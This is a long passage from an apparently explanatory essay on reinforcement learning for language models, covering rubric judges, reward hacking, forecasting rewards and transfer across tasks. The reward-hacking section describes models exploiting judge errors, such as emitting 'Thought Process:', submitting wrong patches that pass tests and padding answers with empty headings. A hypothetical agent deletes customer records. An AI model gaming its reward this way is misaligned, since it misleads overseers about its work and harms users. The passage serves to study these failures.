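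Proof checkers can verify that a result is correct, but not that it is useful. Sanderson imagined an AI that spends ten years extending Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, unsupervised. Every result would be correct, but many might be useless. He suggested rewarding proofs that need only a few compact concepts, since good theories tend to compress what they explain, but he doesn't think that would be easy to measure. Tao is more doubtful. He said the value of an idea depends on what later people do with it, so training may never work for such judgements as it does for "much more localized problems". Mathematicians also don't fully agree on what to reward. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao thinks AI's success at proofs means mathematicians must think about their goals and values.

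### Rubrics and model judges

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks without a strict check. One common method is to have another language model, the judge, apply a rubric, or list of criteria, to each answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using reference answers as a guide. In one version, an essential criterion has weight 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

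A rubric for a question about sudden chest pain might require the answer to tell the patient to call an ambulance (essential), ask about other symptoms (important), mention possible causes (optional) and avoid false reassurance (pitfall). An answer that does everything except ask about other symptoms earns 2.2 of 2.9 possible points, a score of 0.76. Rubrics allow partial credit, and a judge can apply them in seconds.

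Rubrics also work better than asking a judge for an overall mark without one. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's marks from 1 to 10, 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used a rubric to give its mark. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%.

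In the main HealthBench comparison, however, the same model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers in both training and the final test, so any trick that fooled it in training would also have raised the test score. Such tricks cannot easily explain a second result, a relative gain of up to 7% over plain marks on multiple-choice science questions, because those questions have known answers. Sanderson suspects a deeper limit for writing, which is that models can tell a B essay from an A essay, but not an A essay from one that people would want to read.

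### Reward hacking

Every verifier makes mistakes, and their effect depends on whether the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

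$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has $J = 0.7$, so the model should learn at about 70% of the normal rate. Some models can tolerate large random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model's performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

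Errors that the model can trigger are far more dangerous. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase, and the model uses the phrase in 1% of its attempts. The flaw would look negligible in an ordinary audit. But on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, using the phrase raises its chance of reward to 100%. Training makes the phrase more common, and unlike a real solution, it works on every problem. Eventually nearly all answers contain it, and the judge is wrong nearly all the time. This is called reward hacking. Because training reinforces errors that the model can exploit, their frequency before training is a poor guide to their frequency afterwards. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer.

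Programs that check results can also reward work that doesn't solve the intended problem. In a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an attacker could find a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks. Even Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement is a wrong translation of the original problem, the model can earn the reward without solving the original.

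In *Rubric Dropout*, which Scale AI presented in September, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how reward hacking develops when the reward comes from a rubric. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, they tested the models on a separate benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, which is why developers don't use such judges for every attempt during training.

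On the medical prompts, both judges' scores rose until about update 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the scientific prompts, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 percentage points from its peak. Answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" but contained little information. The stronger judge may also be biased, but a constant bias could not make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rose.

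The paper's remedy is to remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each update. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed. For the largest model, removing about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine.

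The remedy slows hacking but does not stop it, since the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without it. A developer who can occasionally consult the stronger judge could therefore do better by stopping training at the peak, where the science model trained without the remedy scored 67.5%.

A better judge helps, but it cannot make up for a poor rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took the criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy and asked three leading models whether it really satisfied them. On medical prompts, the share of these criteria that all three said were unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, the three models preferred its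 answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer and less accurate, probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to accuracy and things to avoid. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but they can't list every way it could be wrong or long-winded.

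The premise about checkable tasks is too strong if it means that training needs an exact check, since these results show that models also improve when another model judges them. The improvement lasts only until exploiting the judge's mistakes becomes easier than writing better answers, and a developer needs a better measure of quality than the judge to notice when that happens.

### Predictions scored later

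Developers can also check a model's answers against real events, if they have a way to deal with the delay. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights to forecast events whose outcomes were already known. For each of 5,120 questions, they gave it only news from before a cutoff date and asked for the probability $p$ that an event would happen in the following days or weeks. The reward was $\log p$ if the event occurred and $\log(1-p)$ if it did not. With this rule, a model gets the highest reward on average by reporting its actual estimate of the probability.

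They tested the model on 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The model scored 0.247 before training and 0.179 afterwards. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size that had not received this training.

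*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a method that goes further by letting the model find its own evidence.

The questions came from the betting market Polymarket, and filters kept out anything published after each question's cutoff. The trained model's probabilities matched actual frequencies 30% to 40% better than before training, and it needed 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8.

A single outcome is still a noisy reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of rolling a die. The correct probability of a six is one in six, but when a six comes up, a model that was certain of it gets a higher reward than one that answered one in six. This noise averages out only over many questions.

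Forecasting avoids the problem of repeatability because a forecast doesn't change the event. A thousand copies of a model can predict the same past court ruling, and each prediction can be checked against the record. But if a model proposes an argument that nobody made in court, the record doesn't show how the judge would have ruled on it. Developers can therefore use old cases to train a model to predict rulings, which is useful to a lawyer, but they can't use them to directly reward the model for persuading a judge.

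In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied delayed rewards to the judgement that Ord considers so hard to train. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights rose from 69.7% to 82.7% overall, from 79.9% to 89.7% in mathematics, and from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers published after the training period. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so models also acquire much of this judgement in other ways.

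Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. Like any model trained against a judge, the second model can exploit the judge's mistakes. Citations also measure the attention a paper gets within a few years more directly than its lasting worth, so Galois's papers would have lost citation comparisons for decades.

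## Transfer to other subjects and to open-ended questions

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that training a model on checkable tasks does not reliably improve it at work for which developers have no good reward. In the most careful tests of this premise, researchers train a model to answer questions in one subject, then test it on other subjects or on questions with no single right answer.

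### What can distort the measurement

A model's score can change after training for reasons that have little to do with skill, such as the format of its answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B-Base on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, and the model solved 9.8% of them. Many of its programs failed only because they contained the written-out code for a line break instead of an actual new line. Automatically converting these to line breaks raised the score to 43.1%. Without the conversion, training that fixed this error would have seemed to quadruple the model's programming ability.

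Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, found that scores fall when the number of options differs between training and test. If a model is trained on questions with four options and tested on law questions with ten, both the subject and the number of options change, so a lower score can't be attributed to the subject alone.

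Earlier exposure is harder to remove. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may raise a chemistry score only by making the model reason more carefully about what it learned in pre-training. That is useful transfer, but it doesn't show that training on mathematics can replace knowledge the model lacks. Contamination is the extreme case, in which the test questions were in the pre-training data and the model becomes better at recalling the answers. Using a test newer than the model avoids contamination. Yin and colleagues used the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition held after the Qwen3 models came out, and average accuracy rose on that exam too. However, it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

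The starting model matters as much as any of these. A base model often rambles or never gives a final answer, so almost any training helps it, while a model that has already learned to answer questions has less to gain.

### Eighteen models and three controlled runs

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 openly available models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables). On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

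A few extreme cases account for much of that contrast. Five of the 18 models had scores that rose or fell by more than 20 points, either in their training subjects or in others. Without those five, the average gain is 1.5 points in the training subjects and zero in others. At least some of the extreme changes probably reflect failures to format answers correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, scored 0.5% on MBPP before reinforcement learning and 76.8% afterwards, though it could surely write simple Python before the training. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the models gained nothing in other subjects than that they got worse.

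The 18 models also differed in their training data and methods. To isolate the effect of the subject, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from one area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points overall on everything else. It improved on several programming tests, for instance from 47.4% to 51.4% on MBPP, but hardly changed on legal questions and fell from 52.0% to 44.7% on financial questions. The gap grew in longer runs. After 100 updates, the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere, and after 1,200 it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

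The copy trained on knowledge questions earned 71% more reward over the course of training, but its scores on the knowledge tests fell, and its clearest gains were in mathematics. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. In their view, mathematics and code follow similar steps, whereas legal and medical questions have little in common even with each other. To check, they had one model solve 1,470 of the test problems and another label each step of the solutions, for example as planning or verifying. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between areas, with 0 meaning no difference. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. However, it was only 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and training on mathematics did not improve the knowledge scores either, so similarity of steps can't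 be the whole explanation.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and this time the model also improved outside mathematics, by an average of 1.4 points. Scores on some tests changed much more, in both directions. The model's score on medical exam questions rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Training on mathematics problems adds no medical knowledge, so the information needed for many of those medical answers must already have been in the model, even though it had not produced them.

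### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report results that look much more favourable to transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, one by GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on correct worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores in per cent. "Other reasoning" covers science, programming, medical exams and a planning test called ACPBench. "Non-reasoning" covers questions about a given conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting invented facts.

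| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other reasoning without ACPBench | Non-reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 |

ACPBench needs its own column because the base model scored only 10.7% on it, although the questions were multiple-choice and guessing would normally do better. Most of the rise to 65.4% probably reflects the model learning to choose an option. Reinforcement learning still produced substantial gains on the other tests. After training only on mathematics, the model improved from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming. Fine-tuning brought almost no gain on those tests taken together, and it more than halved the average score on non-reasoning tests.

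This is probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on text it produced itself and leaves most of its behaviour unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's ranking of possible next tokens with the base model's. When they asked for a resignation email, the ranking differed at 14 tokens for the model trained by reinforcement learning and at 158 for the fine-tuned one. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in an email.

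The comparison is slightly unfair to fine-tuning, because its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was fifty times higher than for reinforcement learning. Smaller adjustments might have done less damage. But Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of models that other groups had trained with various settings. All the fine-tuned models did worse on non-reasoning tasks than before, while all the models trained by reinforcement learning except DAPO-Qwen-32B did better.

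The transferability index can mislead as a summary measure. It divides the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics. One model fine-tuned on short solutions without extended reasoning scored 741.5 on this index for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Its score was high because it improved very little at mathematics and rose from 10.7% to 69.3% on ACPBench.

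Reinforcement learning on software tasks can also improve performance in other subjects. In *SWE-RL* (2025), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on records of real changes to public software projects, rewarding it for patches similar to those the human developers had written. The model improved on five kinds of task outside this training, including mathematics and general language understanding, while a version fine-tuned on the same kind of material got worse on average.

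Sutton's claim that there is no transfer anywhere is therefore too strong. Hu and colleagues' results do not really contradict that conclusion, because their 1.5-billion-weight model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It solved 84.2% of the MATH-500 problems before the experiment began, while Huan and colleagues' base model solved 60.4%. The first period of reinforcement learning seems to teach a model to work through a problem and commit to an answer, which helps in nearly every subject. Once a model can do that, further practice on mathematics mostly improves its performance in that subject.

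### What the model already knew

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports this account with a wider range of subjects. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, when they trained on other subjects. Logic, simulation and tables are rarer in that data, and the models had to train on those subjects themselves to improve much. Transfer was therefore strongest where the models had already learned the most in pre-training. This counts against the companies' bet, because transfer would be most valuable in the subjects a model knows least about.

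Keeping only training problems of suitable difficulty improved results in the training subject but harmed transfer to other subjects. Developers who tune training to one benchmark may therefore lose some generality without noticing.

In experiments with natural subjects, nobody knows exactly what the model had learned before. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, avoided part of this problem by generating their questions. Each question describes ten yes-or-no variables and how they influence one another, with all the probabilities, and asks for a new probability. The questions come in three types, which a barometer can illustrate:

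- **Association.** How likely is a storm if the barometer reads low?
- **Intervention.** How likely is a storm if someone pushes the needle down by hand?
- **Counterfactual.** The barometer read low and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the needle up?

Complexity, the number of variables that matter for the answer, varies separately from question type, so the questions can include a simple counterfactual and a complicated intervention. The researchers can therefore tell whether a model fails because the reasoning is of a new kind or because it requires more steps.

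They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights on 8,000 questions of one type (association, intervention or counterfactual), using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, and tested them on all three types. An answer counted as correct only if its probabilities were right to within 0.01. On question types not seen in training, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning in the two larger models. In those models, it also did better on new questions of the trained type when that type was association or intervention, particularly on complex questions. When the trained type was counterfactual, reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning on new counterfactual questions at every model size.

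Reinforcement learning failed on the model with 3 billion weights. Before training, this model tried to work through the probabilities step by step but rarely succeeded. Those attempts received almost no reward, so the model learned to stop reasoning and state an answer directly. The larger models succeeded often enough for training to reinforce their reasoning, and they then made fewer errors in both the problem setup and the arithmetic. The experiments on new abilities also showed that reinforcement learning needs some initial success.

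The design favours reinforcement learning in one respect, because the fine-tuned models learned to give the answer without reasoning. The main comparison is therefore partly between reasoning and not reasoning. A model with 32 billion weights that reasoned without special training beat the fine-tuned model of the same size.

A model that has learned a good method may not use it on unfamiliar problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model learned to solve equations between strings of letters in which several inputs could lead to the same output. On problems like those in its training, it derived the answer step by step. On unfamiliar problems, it went back to trying candidates one by one, which did not work. When the training also included equations with exactly one matching input for each output, the model used derivation on the unfamiliar problems too, and its scores improved.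 It had been able to apply the method all along, but it did not tend to choose it until it was also trained on a related task.

### Questions without a checkable answer

Advice, explanations and essays are further from mathematics than chemistry is, because the model also has to judge what a good answer would be. Yin and colleagues measured transfer in both directions between mathematics and these open-ended tasks. They varied the questions a model practised on separately from the kind of reward it received, whereas earlier comparisons had usually changed both together.

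Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems for some copies, web questions with known answers (mostly in science) for others, and ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, for the rest. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with the correct one or from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model had no access to the correct answers.

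The table shows percentage scores on four of the tests. HumanEval contains programming problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests, and a judge model decides whether each answer is better than one from an older version of GPT-4.

| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
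| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier seems to have greatly improved the base model's answers to open-ended requests, but much of the gain came from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, the share of answers that ran on until they reached the length limit fell from 25.6% to 3.2% after the training. When Yin and colleagues gave the same training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, its AlpacaEval score rose only from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. The two models also differ in family and size, but the contrast fits the other evidence on starting models. For a model that already answers properly, the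 smaller gains are the better guide to what this training would add.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from chat requests to mathematics, was much stronger. The model trained on chat requests did almost as well on MATH-500 as the one trained on mathematics, although only 4.4% of the requests concerned mathematics or statistics. Training on just 1,000 chat requests raised the score to 76.4%. Better formatting explains little of this, because only 1.8% of the base model's answers on that test were misformatted, and training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0%. A thousand chat requests can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, so training must have drawn out ability it already had. The model trained on mathematics kept a small advantage on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME competitions compared with 11.7% for the model trained on chat requests.

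The verifier is weak in open-ended work because it gives the same reward to a clear solution and a confusing one if both end in the right number. Adding more questions doesn't change that. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached 30.3% on AlpacaEval, no better than the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. The reward model does distinguish between clear and confusing answers, but it helped much more when the prompts were chat requests than when they were competition problems, which mostly don't leave room for such differences.

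The evaluation could be circular, since a reward model and a judge model may favor the same kinds of answers. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge on AlpacaEval, the scores were much lower but the order was the same, with 21.9% for the model trained on chat and 8.9% for the one trained on mathematics with a verifier. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model still led by 77.0% to 62.8% after a correction for length and formatting. A preference for long answers with many headings is therefore unlikely to explain the gap by itself, though all the judges were language models.

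### Does the reasoning itself improve?

A model can give better answers to general questions without thinking about them any better. Reasoning models write out their thinking before the answer, so researchers can test the two parts separately. *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA* (Li, Pang and Yu, 2026) does this by having one model write the thinking and another write the answer.

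Li and colleagues first used three Qwen3 models of different sizes. On hard mathematics problems, the 1.7-billion-weight model scored 67.0% with its own thinking and 82.5% with the thinking of the 8-billion-weight model. Letting the larger model also write the answer added one more point. On the general requests in AlpacaEval, the larger model's thinking raised the score from 46.0% to 56.6%, and letting it also write the answer raised the score to 67.7%. They conclude that thinking matters much less for general questions than for mathematics.

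This experiment doesn't support the paper's title, because it compares models of different sizes rather than the same model before and after RLVR. Better thinking also helped substantially on the general requests, by nearly 11 points. The thinking on a mathematics problem usually contains the final result, so the second model only has to copy it, whereas a model given a good plan for an essay still has to write the essay.

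In a second, more informative experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO directly on general questions written by experts, using a reward model. The average reward rose from 0.184 to 0.218. Combining the model's thinking from after training with its way of answering from before training achieved only 2% of this gain, while the reverse combination achieved 90%. The model had learned to write answers that the reward model scored higher, but its thinking had barely changed.

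The effect was weaker in other models. In one that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, the new thinking alone raised the reward by 11%, compared with 25% for the fully trained model. The contrast with mathematics is also less clear than Li and colleagues suggest. After training on mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 7.6 points with the new thinking alone and by 7.45 points with the new way of answering alone.

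Their explanation is that a wrong step in a mathematics problem usually spoils the result, whereas a reward model can give a high score to a better-written answer with mediocre reasoning behind it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found something similar on tasks with checkable answers. Where the written reasoning had little influence on the answer and did little to help a reader verify it, models trained to answer directly did about as well as models trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason first did about 18 percentage points better. Training therefore improves reasoning when the reward depends on it, and a checkable answer does not guarantee that it does.

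Li and colleagues propose a two-phase remedy called START. In the first phase, the model writes both the thinking and the answer, but the program adjusts the weights based only on the thinking tokens. The model can then increase its reward only through thinking that leads to better answers. In the second phase, the program trains both parts as usual.

With this method, Qwen3-1.7B's answers beat those of the model trained with plain GRPO in 59% of comparisons. When the untrained answer-writer worked from each model's thinking, the answers based on START's thinking won 68% of the time. The thinking addressed the user's needs in 90% of cases, compared with 55% after plain GRPO. However, the final reward was only slightly higher, at 0.220 compared with 0.218. START is an improvement that takes little extra compute and shows that the thinking can be trained on general questions, but it still depends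 on a reward model and inherits that model's errors.

### Training on several subjects at once

If transfer is uneven, developers can train on more subjects. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025), from NVIDIA, combined mathematics with questions from science, law, the humanities and social sciences, and kept only questions whose answers a program could check. Compared with the base model, accuracy rose by 30.1 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 12.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects. A mixture with twice as much general material as mathematics worked best overall. Training on any one subject would probably have produced part of these gains, since the comparison is with a raw base model.

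*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared training a model on a mixture of subjects with training separate specialists and then merging their weights into one model. It found little interference between mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, and the subjects that demand the most reasoning helped each other.

Hu and colleagues had less success with a mixture of 13,333 problems from each of their three areas. Their small model gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 2.2 on knowledge questions and 3.6 in mathematics. The loss in mathematics came mainly from MATH-500, where the score fell from 84.2% to 66.0%, while the score on another competition, the AMC, rose. Several of their models trained only on mathematics also dropped to about 73% on MATH-500 while improving on the other mathematics tests. A change in how the models presented their answers, or in how the program graded them,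 could explain these drops better than a conflict between subjects.

Improving performance on open-ended questions requires training on open-ended prompts with a suitable reward. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems with chat requests and scored both halves with the reward model, the MATH-500 score stayed almost the same, at 78.6%, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.3% to 54.0%. Scoring the mathematics half with the verifier instead improved mathematics performance slightly but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 46.5%.

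The order of training mattered too. A model that trained first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, both higher than either kind of training achieved alone. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage reduced the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%. Two runs of the same mixture with different random seeds differed by up to 2 points on most tests, so small differences between these recipes could be due to chance.

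### From small models to the leading ones

Experiments like these are possible because the models are small and open. Researchers can train ten copies that differ in one respect, but nobody outside the leading companies can do this with a model like GPT-6. Those companies train their models on many subjects at once, so it is hard to trace an improvement in legal advice back to practice on code. Small models therefore provide the best available evidence about causes, but the effects may differ in size in larger models.

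Some of the failures should disappear with scale. The causal reasoning experiments found a threshold between 3 and 7 billion weights, and training on the wrong type of question generally hurt less as the models grew. Hu and colleagues report that larger models did not transfer better, but their evidence is weak because they compared only a few pairs of published models, and in one pair the smaller model was a Llama and the larger a Qwen.

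Some of the successes should also disappear in leading models. These models already finish their answers and put them in the requested form, so they can't repeat a jump from 4.3% to 29.9% on AlpacaEval. A system with a stronger base has more knowledge for reinforcement learning to draw out, but earlier training may already have drawn out most of it.

The controlled runs differ most from the companies' training in variety. They used one subject, or at most six, and lasted from 60 to several thousand updates, while the companies are betting on thousands of environments. The General-Reasoner result suggests that adding more checkable questions does little for conversation. It is weaker evidence about environments in which a model has to search for information, use tools and recover from its own mistakes, because practice there rewards habits that short questions never require. Yin and colleagues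 limited each training answer to a single reply of about 3,000 tokens, and an agent repairing software can use that many before it finds the right file.

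## Transfer from training environments to real work

An agent that has practised thousands of times in a simulated office may still fail in a real one because the simulation left something out. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. In November 2026, Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* illustrated it with walking and hammering. The start-up Figure trained a simulated robot to walk by reinforcement learning, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. The same approach worked much less well when researchers tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail. Walking is easier to simulate because the floor does not move in response to the robot, whereas a hammer moves and slips in the hand, and a technique that relies on slightly wrong simulated friction fails on a real nail.

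The gap between training environments and real work is very small for programming and formal proof. Python follows the same rules in a training container as on a customer's server, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof in the same way everywhere. Most other professions involve people, whom nobody can simulate accurately.

### What a simulation leaves out

Suppose a company trains two agents to handle refunds in a simulated online shop. Software resets the shop after each attempt, so mistakes have no lasting effect. Agent A settles 90% of cases correctly but deletes the customer's records in 2% of them, while agent B settles 88% correctly and never deletes anything. A pass/fail reward favours A because it treats a deletion like any other failure. If a lost record costs a real shop as much as 100 correct refunds are worth, A loses the value of 1.1 correct refunds per case on average, while B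 gains the value of 0.88. Developers can add a penalty for deletions, but only if they think of that risk.

The simulated shop also has fixed rules, while a real shop changes its policies. Real customers who notice that the agent accepts a certain excuse will start using it. An attempt in the simulation ends when the case closes, but a real shop may not learn for months whether the customer came back.

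Goals are also clearer in training than in real work. When DeepSeek generated practice tasks for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it kept only those that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts. This makes sense for GRPO, which gets no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, but it means that every task has a solution. Such tasks cannot teach an agent when to report that a request is impossible or when to ask what the customer meant.

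Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers which technical obstacle would most likely explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, named a persistent sim-to-real gap, in which AI is extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but blocked everywhere else. He considers this unlikely because "we do actually see this kind of generalization" from reinforcement learning already. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after about a month. He thinks models still hold research back because their judgement is weaker than people's and they can't check their own work well enough.

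*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Zhang Yaqi's Chinese summary of the conversation, reports Schulman as saying that the field depends heavily on generalisation that nobody can predict, and that researchers had no prior reason to expect training on checkable tasks to help with less checkable ones. It also reports that Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, thinks reinforcement learning has worked so well partly because skill carries over from shorter to longer tasks. If he is right, Patel's worry that short practice doesn't prepare a model for long jobs is too pessimistic.

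### Practice in one environment, tests in another

Controlled experiments with small models support the third premise of the sceptical argument better than Millidge's impression suggests. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one text environment at a time and tested them in five. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it makes items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid and handles objects. The table gives the larger model's scores in per cent.

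| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The larger model gained 41 points on average in the environment where it was trained, but only 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the larger model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

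Most of the score changes in unfamiliar environments were gains, 15 out of 20 for the larger model. The largest was an 18-point gain in WebShop after training in SearchQA. Before this training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, but afterwards it searched for the important details. Training in other environments did not raise the average score in SearchQA or ALFWorld. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so an agent used to other commands gets no hint about what to change.

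The worst result was in WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues suspect that the agent came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI shows at every turn. They did not test this by training without the list, and their other results fit the explanation poorly. The same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%. It also slightly improved the larger model's scores in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which, like WebShop, do not show such a list.

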